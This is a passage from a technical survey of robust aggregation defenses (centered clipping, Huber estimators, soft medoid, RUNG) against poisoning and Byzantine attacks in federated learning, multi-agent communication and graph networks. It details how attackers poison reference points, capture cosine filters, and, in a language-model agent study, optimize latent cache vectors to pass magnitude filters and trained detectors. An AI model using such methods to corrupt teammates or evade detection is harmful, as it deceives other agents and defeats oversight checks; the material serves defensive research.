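An attacker can also exploit the radius when the reference point never moves. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack on gradients. The paper calls its target centered clipping, but the rule it defines measures length from zero, so it is norm clipping. The attackers start from an honest gradient, push each entry against its sign, and use binary search to find the largest push that still fits inside the radius.

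With 50 clients, a clipping radius of 10 and CIFAR-10 images, five attackers reduced accuracy from 66% to 11%. When they had to estimate the honest gradients from their own data, accuracy still fell to 14%. The ALIE attack left accuracy at 49%. The attackers didn't need to know the exact radius, as long as they didn't guess too low. When they assumed a radius of 1, accuracy stayed at 64%, but when they assumed 100 or 1000, it fell below 10%. A high guess doesn't weaken the attack, because clipping shortens the message to exactly the radius.

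A radius of 10 let these five attackers add a vector of length 1 to every average, which is probably large compared with the average honest gradient. But a radius of 0.1 was so small that the model reached only 12% accuracy even without attackers.

### What a poisoned reference does to messages

Suppose an acting agent uses its previous aggregate as the reference point and takes one clipping step per time step. Suppose also that the honest mean $h$ stays the same, every honest residual is shorter than $\tau$, and the $f$ compromised teammates always push at full length in the same direction. The honest messages pull the estimate back in proportion to its error, so the error settles at $f\tau/(n-f)$, the same bias as when the receiver repeats the clipping step on one set of messages. With one attacker among five and a radius of 1, the error grows from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles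 at 0.25. The attackers cannot raise this limit by moving their messages, since the formula already assumes that the whole push is harmful. If the honest mean moves by a distance $g$ at every time step and the honest residuals still fit within the radius, the limit rises to $f(\tau+g)/(n-f)$.

The result changes when honest residuals are longer than the radius, because the honest messages then can't pull back in proportion to the error. With long messages, much of each residual is ordinary variation in directions that have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose each honest message is a distance $s$ from the honest mean, at a right angle to the attackers' push. At an error of size $e$, every honest residual has length $\sqrt{e^2+s^2}$. Clipping scales them all by the same factor, their sideways parts cancel, and the pulls balance when

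$$(n-f)\,\frac{\tau e}{\sqrt{e^2+s^2}} = f\tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{f s}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}.$$

With one attacker among five, the error settles at $0.26s$ for any radius that still clips the honest messages. A smaller radius reduces the honest senders' influence as much as the attacker's, so the drift is slower but ends at the same error. This may partly explain why cutting the radius from 1 to 0.1 gave no consistent protection against ROP.

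The bias can be much larger if teammates disagree along the direction of the attack. Suppose two honest teammates send 0 and two send 10, so the honest mean is 5, and the receiver starts with its reference point at 5 and a clipping radius of 1. After clipping, the honest pulls are -1, -1, 1 and 1, which cancel. A compromised teammate that always sends a value 1 below the reference point then moves the estimate by 0.2 per time step. After 20 steps the estimate is 1, and it eventually settles at 0.5. The error is then 4.5, or 18 times the predicted $f\tau/(n-f)$. If the reference point had stayed fixed at 5, the error would have been 0.2 at every time step.

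Even in this case, the error is bounded by how far apart the honest messages are, unless they keep moving away faster than the receiver can follow, in which case it grows without limit. With one attacker among five teammates and a clipping radius of 1, the estimate can move toward the honest messages by at most 0.6 per time step. If the honest messages move by 0.8 per step, the receiver falls another 0.2 behind each time, although it would have kept up with five honest teammates.

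### Why training suffers more

A model's parameters are a running total of past aggregates, so a small bias in each aggregate can become a large error in the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bias formula gives a limit of 0.25 per round for five attackers among 25 and a radius of 1. Training took 6,250 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first three quarters and 0.01 after that. A constant bias of 0.25 would move the parameters a distance of about 120 if nothing counteracted it.

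The honest gradients counteract the attack, but only once the model has become worse. If the loss has curvature $\mu$ in the direction of the attack, a bias of size $b$ holds the model a distance $b/\mu$ from the optimum. With $b = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.01$, that distance is 25. Neural networks usually have many directions with little curvature, in which a model can drift far before the honest gradients offset the bias.

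Özfatura and colleagues tested how much ALIE depends on this accumulation by reversing the sign of its shift every other round. Ordinary ALIE did serious damage against the trimmed mean, but training converged normally under the alternating version, even though each shift was just as large. The damage also doesn't require a poisoned reference point. The trimmed mean has no reference point, but ROP still reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61.9% with momentum of 0.9.

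An agent that uses each aggregate once and then discards it has no such running total, so in the stable case above its error stays at 0.25 for as long as the attack lasts. An agent that adds up reports of movement to track a target would accumulate the bias as a model does. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, might accumulate it too.

### Reference capture

The consequences are worse if the receiver uses the reference point to decide which senders to ignore. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami et al., 2026) studies this in a system that trains an intrusion detector for oilfield networks. Ten simulated sites send model updates, and the servers accept an update only if its norm is not too large and its cosine similarity with a reference update is above a threshold. Unlike centered clipping, this filter tests direction and rejects whole updates.

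The reference was either the previous aggregate or an update that the servers computed from a "root set" of 1,500 examples of network traffic known to be clean. The attackers knew the rule and sent updates chosen to increase the loss, at 95% of the permitted length and with a cosine similarity just above the threshold. The table gives the macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts all 15 traffic classes equally and is 1 for a perfect detector. Both filtered rows use a threshold of zero.

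| Rule | No attack | 2 of 10 sites compromised | 3 of 10 sites compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.706 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Filter, previous aggregate | 0.670 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Filter, clean root set | 0.701 | 0.677 | 0.640 |

With two attackers, the filter that relied on the previous aggregate did far worse than no filter. It rejected 85% of the honest updates, and 97% with three attackers. Aljumaily and colleagues call this reference capture. The attackers' accepted updates turn the aggregate toward them, and the servers then test every site's updates against that aggregate, so honest sites start to fail. With fewer honest updates in the average, the next aggregate turns even further toward the attackers.

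Centered clipping can't collapse in this way because it never rejects a message. However far the reference point drifts, each honest message still pulls it back with a strength of up to $\tau$. Adding a direction test to make centered clipping sensitive to angles would remove that protection if the test compared messages with the previous aggregate. The ROP experiments support this concern, since the honest average had a lower cosine similarity to the reference than the attackers' vectors did.

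A defense that drops the previous aggregate altogether also loses a benefit. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), the server uses the previous aggregate as a shared anchor that draws the clients' updates closer together. On Fashion-MNIST, this improved the geometric median's accuracy by over 25%, though the attackers in that test copied an honest client and didn't target the anchor.

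### Trusted references

The root set prevented the collapse because the attackers could not influence it. However, Aljumaily and colleagues found that backdoors still passed the filter with a success rate of 100%, because backdoor updates are short and point in nearly the same direction as the reference. With three attackers, multi-Krum scored 0.693, better than any version of the filter, but the attackers had tailored their updates to the filter and not to multi-Krum.

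A trusted reference also penalizes honest senders who differ from it. With the threshold at zero and no attackers, the servers rejected 16.5% of honest updates. Lowering the threshold to -0.3 cut this to 0.9%, but attackers could then send more harmful updates, and the score with three attackers fell from 0.640 to 0.571. Capping the length of every accepted update at that of the root update raised the score back to 0.641. The approach also assumes that nobody has tampered with the root set.

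For a team of acting agents, clean examples are easy to collect during training but hard to use as a reference afterwards. A server can use the same 1,500 examples in every round to compute a fresh update for the current model, whereas a receiver would have to predict roughly what honest teammates should be sending at that moment, which is the problem described in the previous section.

### References that keep changing

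Özfatura and colleagues proposed a defense that makes the reference point hard to predict. In sequential centered clipping, the server sorts the clients by the cosine similarity of their vectors with the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters of similar clients. It then forms small groups, called buckets, by drawing one client at random from each cluster. It clips the average of the first bucket around the previous aggregate, uses the result as the reference point for the second bucket, and so on. Colluding attackers with similar vectors should end up in different buckets, and an attacker can't know in advance the reference point for its own bucket.

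In their CIFAR-10 tests with 25 clients, this improved accuracy under every attack they tried, and with momentum of 0.9, accuracy came close to its level without attackers. They acknowledge that the method is weaker when attackers resemble honest clients, as in ALIE, because the sorting then spreads the attackers over several clusters and more than one can land in the same bucket. They recommend momentum to reduce this risk.

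Random buckets have a related problem. *FedSECA* (2024) notes that when there are many attackers, they can appear in most of the buckets. In a small team, even a few attackers are enough. If two of nine teammates are attackers and the receiver forms three random buckets of three, there is a 75% chance that two of the buckets contain an attacker. The version described in *FedSECA* replaces the plain average within each bucket with a robust aggregator, but its experiments use buckets of only two vectors, which is too few to tell which one is wrong.

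Hiding the reference point also does little against long messages. As in the example with (1.5, 100.5), a message far enough away gives nearly the same clipped push from any nearby reference point. The main experiments don't test this because they used ROP with a push of length 1, but Özfatura and colleagues found that pushes of length 1, 10 and 100 worked equally well against ordinary centered clipping.

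Another weakness is that the last bucket has the most influence on the result, because in the published algorithm the reference point moves all the way to a bucket's average if that average is within $\tau$. Suppose the earlier buckets in the running example have brought the reference point to the honest mean, (1.5, 0.5), and the last bucket contains the honest message (2, 1) and the corrupted one, (-20, 0). Their average is (-9, 0.5), so with a radius of 1 the output moves to (0.5, 0.5). The error is 1, five times what an ordinary clipping step from the same reference point would allow. In training, bad draws like this can average out over many rounds, but an acting agent needs a good result at every time step.

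### Private references

*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) shows that one attacker can take over a network that trains models with self-centered clipping, even though there is no shared reference point to attack. The attacker knows the parameters that the honest users exchange. It sends each neighbor a different vector, chosen to cancel the honest contributions and replace them with a target model. The attack takes one round against plain averaging and many rounds against self-centered clipping.

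One test of this attack used MNIST, eight honest users, one attacker and two network layouts. Without the attack, the users' average accuracy was between 63% and 87%, depending on the layout and the clipping radius. The attack reduced it to 9.8% in every case, because the attacker's target model had all its parameters set to zero. The takeover was faster with the radius from He and colleagues' theory, which the attacker could increase, than with a fixed radius of 1.

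A second attack isolates one victim. The attacker sends everyone else a harmless average but cancels what the victim's neighbors send, so the victim stops learning from them. The victim's accuracy fell to between 9% and 24%, while the others kept between 35% and 62%. Agents that message each other directly are exposed to such targeted attacks, which are impossible when a server sends everyone the same model.

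These attacks succeed because each user sends its reference point, which is its own parameters, to its neighbors, and those parameters already contain the attackers' clipped contributions from earlier rounds. An acting agent's own vector can be independent of the attackers' messages if the agent computes it only from its current observations. The attackers can then move each output by at most $f\tau/n$, in addition to any error from the reference point itself, and this shift does not carry over to the next time step. The vector loses this independence if the agent stores the aggregates in memory and uses them to compute its next vector.

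A smaller radius would reduce the remaining influence, but agents would also learn less from their teammates. In model training, it also weakens privacy. According to *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), self-centered clipping makes the updates reveal more about each user's private data because they contain less from other users.

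## Evidence from communicating agents

There appears to be no published test of centered clipping or Huber aggregation on the messages that reinforcement-learning agents learn to send each other before they act. The case for using these rules on such messages rests on mathematics that holds for any vectors and on experiments with gradients and model parameters. Researchers have tested other defenses on learned messages, and some work on language models and graph networks is similar enough to be informative.

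### Defenses tested on learned messages

Most of these defenses don't measure how far one message lies from the others. In the certified defense by Sun and colleagues, an agent chooses an action several times, each time from a small random subset of the messages, and then combines the choices. Smaller subsets are less likely to contain a corrupted message, but they make the agent play worse when nobody attacks. To allow larger subsets, Sun and colleagues suggest removing suspicious senders first. For each teammate, the receiver works out which action it would take on that teammate's message and measures how far this action is from the median of all such actions. This distance is a residual from a reference point, but it is computed on actions instead of messages, so it could catch a message that lies close to the others and still changes the receiver's action.

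Yu and colleagues turn each message into a list of preferences over the available actions and give each list a weight. A trained estimator sets the weight by checking the message against the receiver's own observations. They proved that if a message ranks one action highest, including it always makes that action more likely. The effect grows with the weight. As in an M-estimator, a low weight limits the influence of a false message, but here a message far from all the others can keep a high weight if the receiver's observations support it.

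Xue and colleagues trained a filter that detects corrupted messages and reconstructs them. In one test they corrupted two agents in a team of four, so an honest agent could receive two false messages out of three. No rule that only compares the vectors can handle a majority of false messages. The filter still restored the team's cooperation, but only after many training steps, presumably because it had learned what honest messages look like.

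Connected vehicles exchange much longer messages. In *CP-Guard+* (2025), each vehicle sends a map of 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers per cell, or 262,144 numbers. The receiver uses a trained classifier to identify malicious senders. If honest entries varied by about 1, a clipping radius large enough to leave honest maps unchanged would also let an attacker change a single entry by about 512.

### A filter on language-model caches

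The closest test of a length limit on agents' messages comes from language models. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies teams in which about four specialists per question each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short text and its key-value cache, and the coordinator writes the answer. The cache is the model's working memory, which holds a key vector and a value vector at every layer for each token processed, for later steps to use through attention. The specialists also add a few "latent thoughts", steps of computation that they never turn into text.

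On 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark of split-evidence problems, teams of the small language model Qwen3-4B answered exactly right 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text alone. That gap could be due to chance, but it was wider with the larger Qwen3-8B, which scored 41.5% with caches and 26.2% with text alone.

One specialist per question then became an attacker, altering the vectors of its latent thoughts but not its text. As a defense, a magnitude filter compared the size of each specialist's latent-thought keys with the median of its peers. It removed the specialist's cache if the ratio exceeded 1.25, up to one specialist per question.

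| Attack on the latent thoughts | Exact match, no filter | Exact match, with filter | Attackers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | – | – |
| Random vectors | 0.000 | 0.338 | 65 of 65 |
| Vectors multiplied by 8 | 0.000 | 0.385 | 65 of 65 |
| Random direction, honest magnitude | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 of 65 |
| Optimized direction, honest magnitude | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0 of 65 |

The last attacker used the coordinator's gradients to find vectors that made the right answer unlikely, while matching the magnitude of its honest peers' vectors. Correct answers fell from 21 to 5. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the same attack cut exact match from 0.470 to 0.160, and the filter rejected none of the 100 attackers. The attack needs the coordinator's gradients for each question. When the attacker reused vectors optimized for a neighboring question,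 exact match on HiddenBench fell only to 0.246, a drop that could be due to chance.

The filter rejects caches rather than clipping them, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well clipping would work. Clipping the multiplied vectors to the length of an honest vector would restore almost exactly what the specialist had computed, whereas rejecting them discards its evidence. Random vectors did no harm at that length, so clipping would probably have stopped that attack too. It would not have stopped the optimized vectors, because they were already short enough to pass unchanged.

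A length limit is also weaker here than in a team that averages, because the coordinator attends to the caches. Attention can give one short vector nearly all the weight, so the $\tau/n$ limit on each sender's influence doesn't apply.

A trained detector failed once the attacker also optimized against it. The detector rejected none of the 65 attackers, and exact match was 0.092, compared with 0.108 from dropping specialists at random.

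Teams that exchange text have a similar weakness if they look for outliers among the messages' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) considers a detector that scores every honest message at least $\gamma$ above its cutoff. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between embeddings, the detector accepts every message within $\gamma/L$ of an honest one. One of the paper's attacks, Chaos Seeding, pushes honest agents to disagree, which spreads out their messages and makes a false one harder to detect. The same attack could work on a receiver that sets its clipping radius from the spread of the current messages, because more disagreement increases the radius.

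### A warning that only one agent can give

Brito and Baquero point out that robust aggregators were designed for gradients, and that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. In a separate run that measured how often one specialist was indispensable, the team again answered 21 questions correctly with caches. For 10 of them, removing a single specialist could make the answer wrong. The magnitude filter rejected none of the 253 honest caches, but it measured only size. A rule that measures distance from the other messages is more likely to suppress a specialist that has a fact the others lack.

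For example, suppose five honest teammates report to a receiver. Four see no hazard and send (3, 0). The fifth sees a real one and sends (3, 4). The plain average is (3, 0.8), and a policy trained on such averages can learn that 0.8 in the second coordinate means one teammate has seen a hazard. The table shows how much of the warning remains under other aggregators. Every rule that needs a reference or starting point uses (3, 0), the value it would have if the previous time step had been safe.

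| Aggregator | Output | Share of the warning left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (3, 0.8) | 100% |
| Norm clipping, $\tau = 3$ | (2.76, 0.48) | 60% |
| Huber, $\tau = 1$ | (3, 0.25) | 31% |
| Centered clipping, one step, $\tau = 1$ | (3, 0.2) | 25% |
| Truncated quadratic, $\tau = 1$ | (3, 0) | 0% |
| Radius set by ranking, $f = 1$ | (3, 0) | 0% |

Norm clipping preserves the most of the honest warning because it needs a large radius, at least 3, to leave ordinary messages unchanged. The large radius also helps a compromised teammate, which can send (3, 400) and move the second coordinate to 0.6, further than the honest warning does. Under centered clipping or the Huber estimator, the exaggerated warning has the same effect as the true one. The truncated quadratic, a redescending rule, would keep the whole warning if its radius were above 4, but it would then also accept a false warning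 of the same size in full.

Whether 0.2 is enough to make the car brake depends on how the team was trained. A car that learned from plain averages might brake only when the second coordinate exceeds 0.4, halfway between its values with and without a warning, so it would drive on at 0.2. If the team trains with centered clipping in place, the car can learn to brake at 0.1 instead, but training can't help if the aggregator has reduced the warning to zero.

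Noise in honest messages limits this approach. Suppose each coordinate of an honest message varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the plain average and a threshold of 0.4, the car would brake unnecessarily in about one in 700 safe time steps and miss about one in 700 real warnings. With centered clipping and a threshold of 0.1, both error rates would rise to about 20%. Doubling the clipping radius to 2 and the threshold to 0.2 cuts them to between 5% and 7%, but also doubles how far a compromised teammate can shift the result. With either clipping setting, the car would make far more errors than with the plain average when nobody is attacking.

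None of these rules can distinguish a true warning from a false one, so the receiver needs other evidence, such as its own view of the location the warning describes or the accuracy of the sender's earlier reports.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks are a second comparison because each node combines vectors from its neighbors. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. The neural network predicts a paper's topic from its own words and those of the papers linked to it. An attacker adds or removes links, so a paper receives vectors from unrelated papers. Like acting agents, the neural network uses the combined vectors to make a decision, not to update a shared model.

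Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the average with the soft medoid, a weighted average with weights

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\|x_j - x_i\|\right).$$

A vector far from the others has a large total distance and gets almost no weight. With a small $T$, the rule picks the most central vector, and with a large $T$ it approaches the plain average. Its breakdown point is about one half for any finite $T$, because the weight of a distant vector shrinks exponentially while its distance grows only linearly. On two citation networks, the rule made a neural network's predictions more robust to changed links, by a factor of 3 on Cora ML and 5.5 on Citeseer.

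In the running example, with (-20, 0) as the corrupted message and $T = 1$, the soft medoid returns about (1.27, 0.49). The error is 0.23, close to the Huber estimator's 0.25. The corrupted message itself gets almost no weight, but it adds to the total distance of every honest message. It adds less for the two nearest to it, so those two get most of the weight. In the hazard example, the soft medoid removes the warning entirely.

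Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* that the best existing defenses all penalized distance rather than squared distance, so a false neighbor's pull stayed constant however far away it was. The Huber estimator has the same bias. Their rule, RUNG, gives a neighbor at distance $r$ the weight $\max(0, \frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{\gamma})$, which is zero beyond $\gamma$. They tested it on Cora ML against an attacker who knew the defense and targeted individual papers. The budget in the table is the number of links the attacker could change, relative to the number the targeted paper had. Accuracies are in percent.

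| Method | No attack | Budget 20% | Budget 50% | Budget 100% | Budget 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG with a constant pull | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| Ignoring all neighbors | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the penalty, so the gap between their results is good evidence that a redescending rule can help a lot when there are many false neighbors. At a budget of 20%, the gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

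At a budget of 200%, false neighbors can outnumber real ones two to one, and no rule could withstand that using the neighbors' vectors alone. RUNG holds up because it also draws each node toward its own original vector, which the node falls back on when its neighbors look too different. This explains why RUNG's accuracy stays near that of a network that ignores neighbors, and why it is no better than such a network at budgets of 50% and above. RUNG did better when the attacker spread its changes over the whole graph. With 20% of all links changed, it reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for the network that ignores neighbors. With 40% changed, the two were equally accurate.

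RUNG had two advantages in this test over the same rule in a team. First, linked papers usually share a topic, so a distant vector is a fairly reliable sign of a false link. Hou and colleagues left graphs without this property mostly to future work. Second, the attacker could only use the vectors of existing papers, while a compromised teammate can construct any vector, including one just inside $\gamma$. Even with this limit, the attacker responded to RUNG by adding links between papers with similar vectors.

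Later tests found similar results. In *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025), an attack that changed 5% of the links in the Cora graph lowered an ordinary graph neural network's accuracy from 81.5% to 55.3%, and RUNG's from 84.1% to 75.5%. When the attack instead made small changes to the nodes' features, accuracy fell to 72.3% for the ordinary network and 77.0% for RUNG, a much smaller gap. This makes sense, because rejecting distant vectors doesn't help much when many vectors are slightly wrong. The paper's own method, which also uses uncertainty estimates, did better than RUNG against both attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes RUNG among its defenses.

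*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) aggregates with an expectile, which minimizes squared errors as the mean does but weights errors above and below the estimate differently. The network learns these weights. In the hazard example, an expectile that weights upward errors nine times as heavily would return 2.77 in the second coordinate instead of 0.8, amplifying the lone warning. The paper reports better robustness to perturbed features and links than the mean gives. But a distant vector can pull an expectile without limit, so its breakdown point is still $1/n$, and a compromised teammate could exploit the amplification.

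### Parameters exchanged during training

Several recent papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning protect training, although their titles suggest a direct test. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) is the easiest to mistake for such a test. Its agents exchange the parameters of two learned models, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts the team's current reward. Every agent can see the whole state of the environment, so the agents don't need messages to act.

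In that paper's defense, each agent sends its parameters to its neighbors, which forward them. A receiver accepts a set of parameters only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt one transmission per time step, three routes and two matching copies are enough. With one or two corrupted transmissions, ten simulated robots learning to form a circle earned as much reward with this defense as they did without an attack. A trimmed mean and a projection-based defense did worse.

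This method never compares one agent's parameters with another's, so an honest agent's unusual vector gets through unchanged. If agents sent their messages this way, a warning from a single agent would also get through. But a compromised agent could send everyone the same lie, and the proof assumes that all agents are honest and only the links are under attack. In the cache study, cryptographic authentication accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that had changed in transit, but it also cannot detect false content from a compromised specialist.

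*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) does use clipping in reinforcement learning with many agents. For each state and action, every agent sends a server one number, an estimate of how good that action is. The server uses half of the numbers to set an upper and a lower limit, clips the other half to those limits, and averages them. With $M$ numbers, a corrupted share $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it sets the limits so that a fraction

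$$8\varepsilon + \frac{24\ln(4/\delta)}{M}$$

of the values lies beyond each one. The fraction has to be below one half, or the limits would cross. For $\delta = 0.05$, this takes more than 210 numbers even if nobody is compromised, so the guarantee says nothing about a team of five. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies robust estimation to noisy rewards and not to messages at all.

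### What a direct test would measure

CommNet would be the natural place to start, because its receivers already average incoming messages. In the version used by *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), messages have 64 entries, and a receiver substitutes a zero vector for a missing message. Norm clipping shortens long message vectors, so it would make them more like missing messages. A message vector's length may also be informative. In a traffic-junction task, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) found that the average length of a car's messages varied with its position, which might help other cars locate the sender.

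Experiments should first measure reward without an attack. Each aggregator should be tested both in a team trained with plain averaging and in a new team trained with that aggregator, since the hazard example suggests that the two results could be very different. A redescending rule would need a robust starting point and scale, as *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning* (2022) recommends. Every comparison should include a team that ignores all messages as the baseline to beat.

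The choice between aggregators should depend on reward under attack rather than distance to the honest mean. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) defines an aggregator as robust to an uncooperative agent if that agent's messages don't make the others do worse at their task. The distance is still worth recording, because nobody knows how well the bounds on it predict lost reward. The attacks also need to be comparable. Standen and colleagues controlled for how often each method attacked, so that a method could not look stronger merely because it attacked at more time steps.

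A test of a clipping defense needs at least one attacker that knows the clipping radius and the reference point and trains against the finished defense. In the cache study, the same filter rejected every crude attacker and none of the adaptive ones, so a test with only oversized or random messages could wrongly suggest that a defense works. If the reference point is the previous aggregate, the test should give the attacker whole episodes to move it.

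Experiments should score rare but vital messages separately. The experimenter could find these messages by removing one teammate's message at a time and checking whether the receiver's action changes, much as Brito and Baquero did with their specialists. If a lone warning matters in one episode out of a hundred, an aggregator that discards every such warning lowers the overall success rate by at most one percentage point, and differences between training runs could easily hide that. The test should include many episodes in which exactly one teammate sees the danger, and as many in which a compromised teammate invents one. Without the invented dangers, a car that brakes at every warning would get a perfect score.
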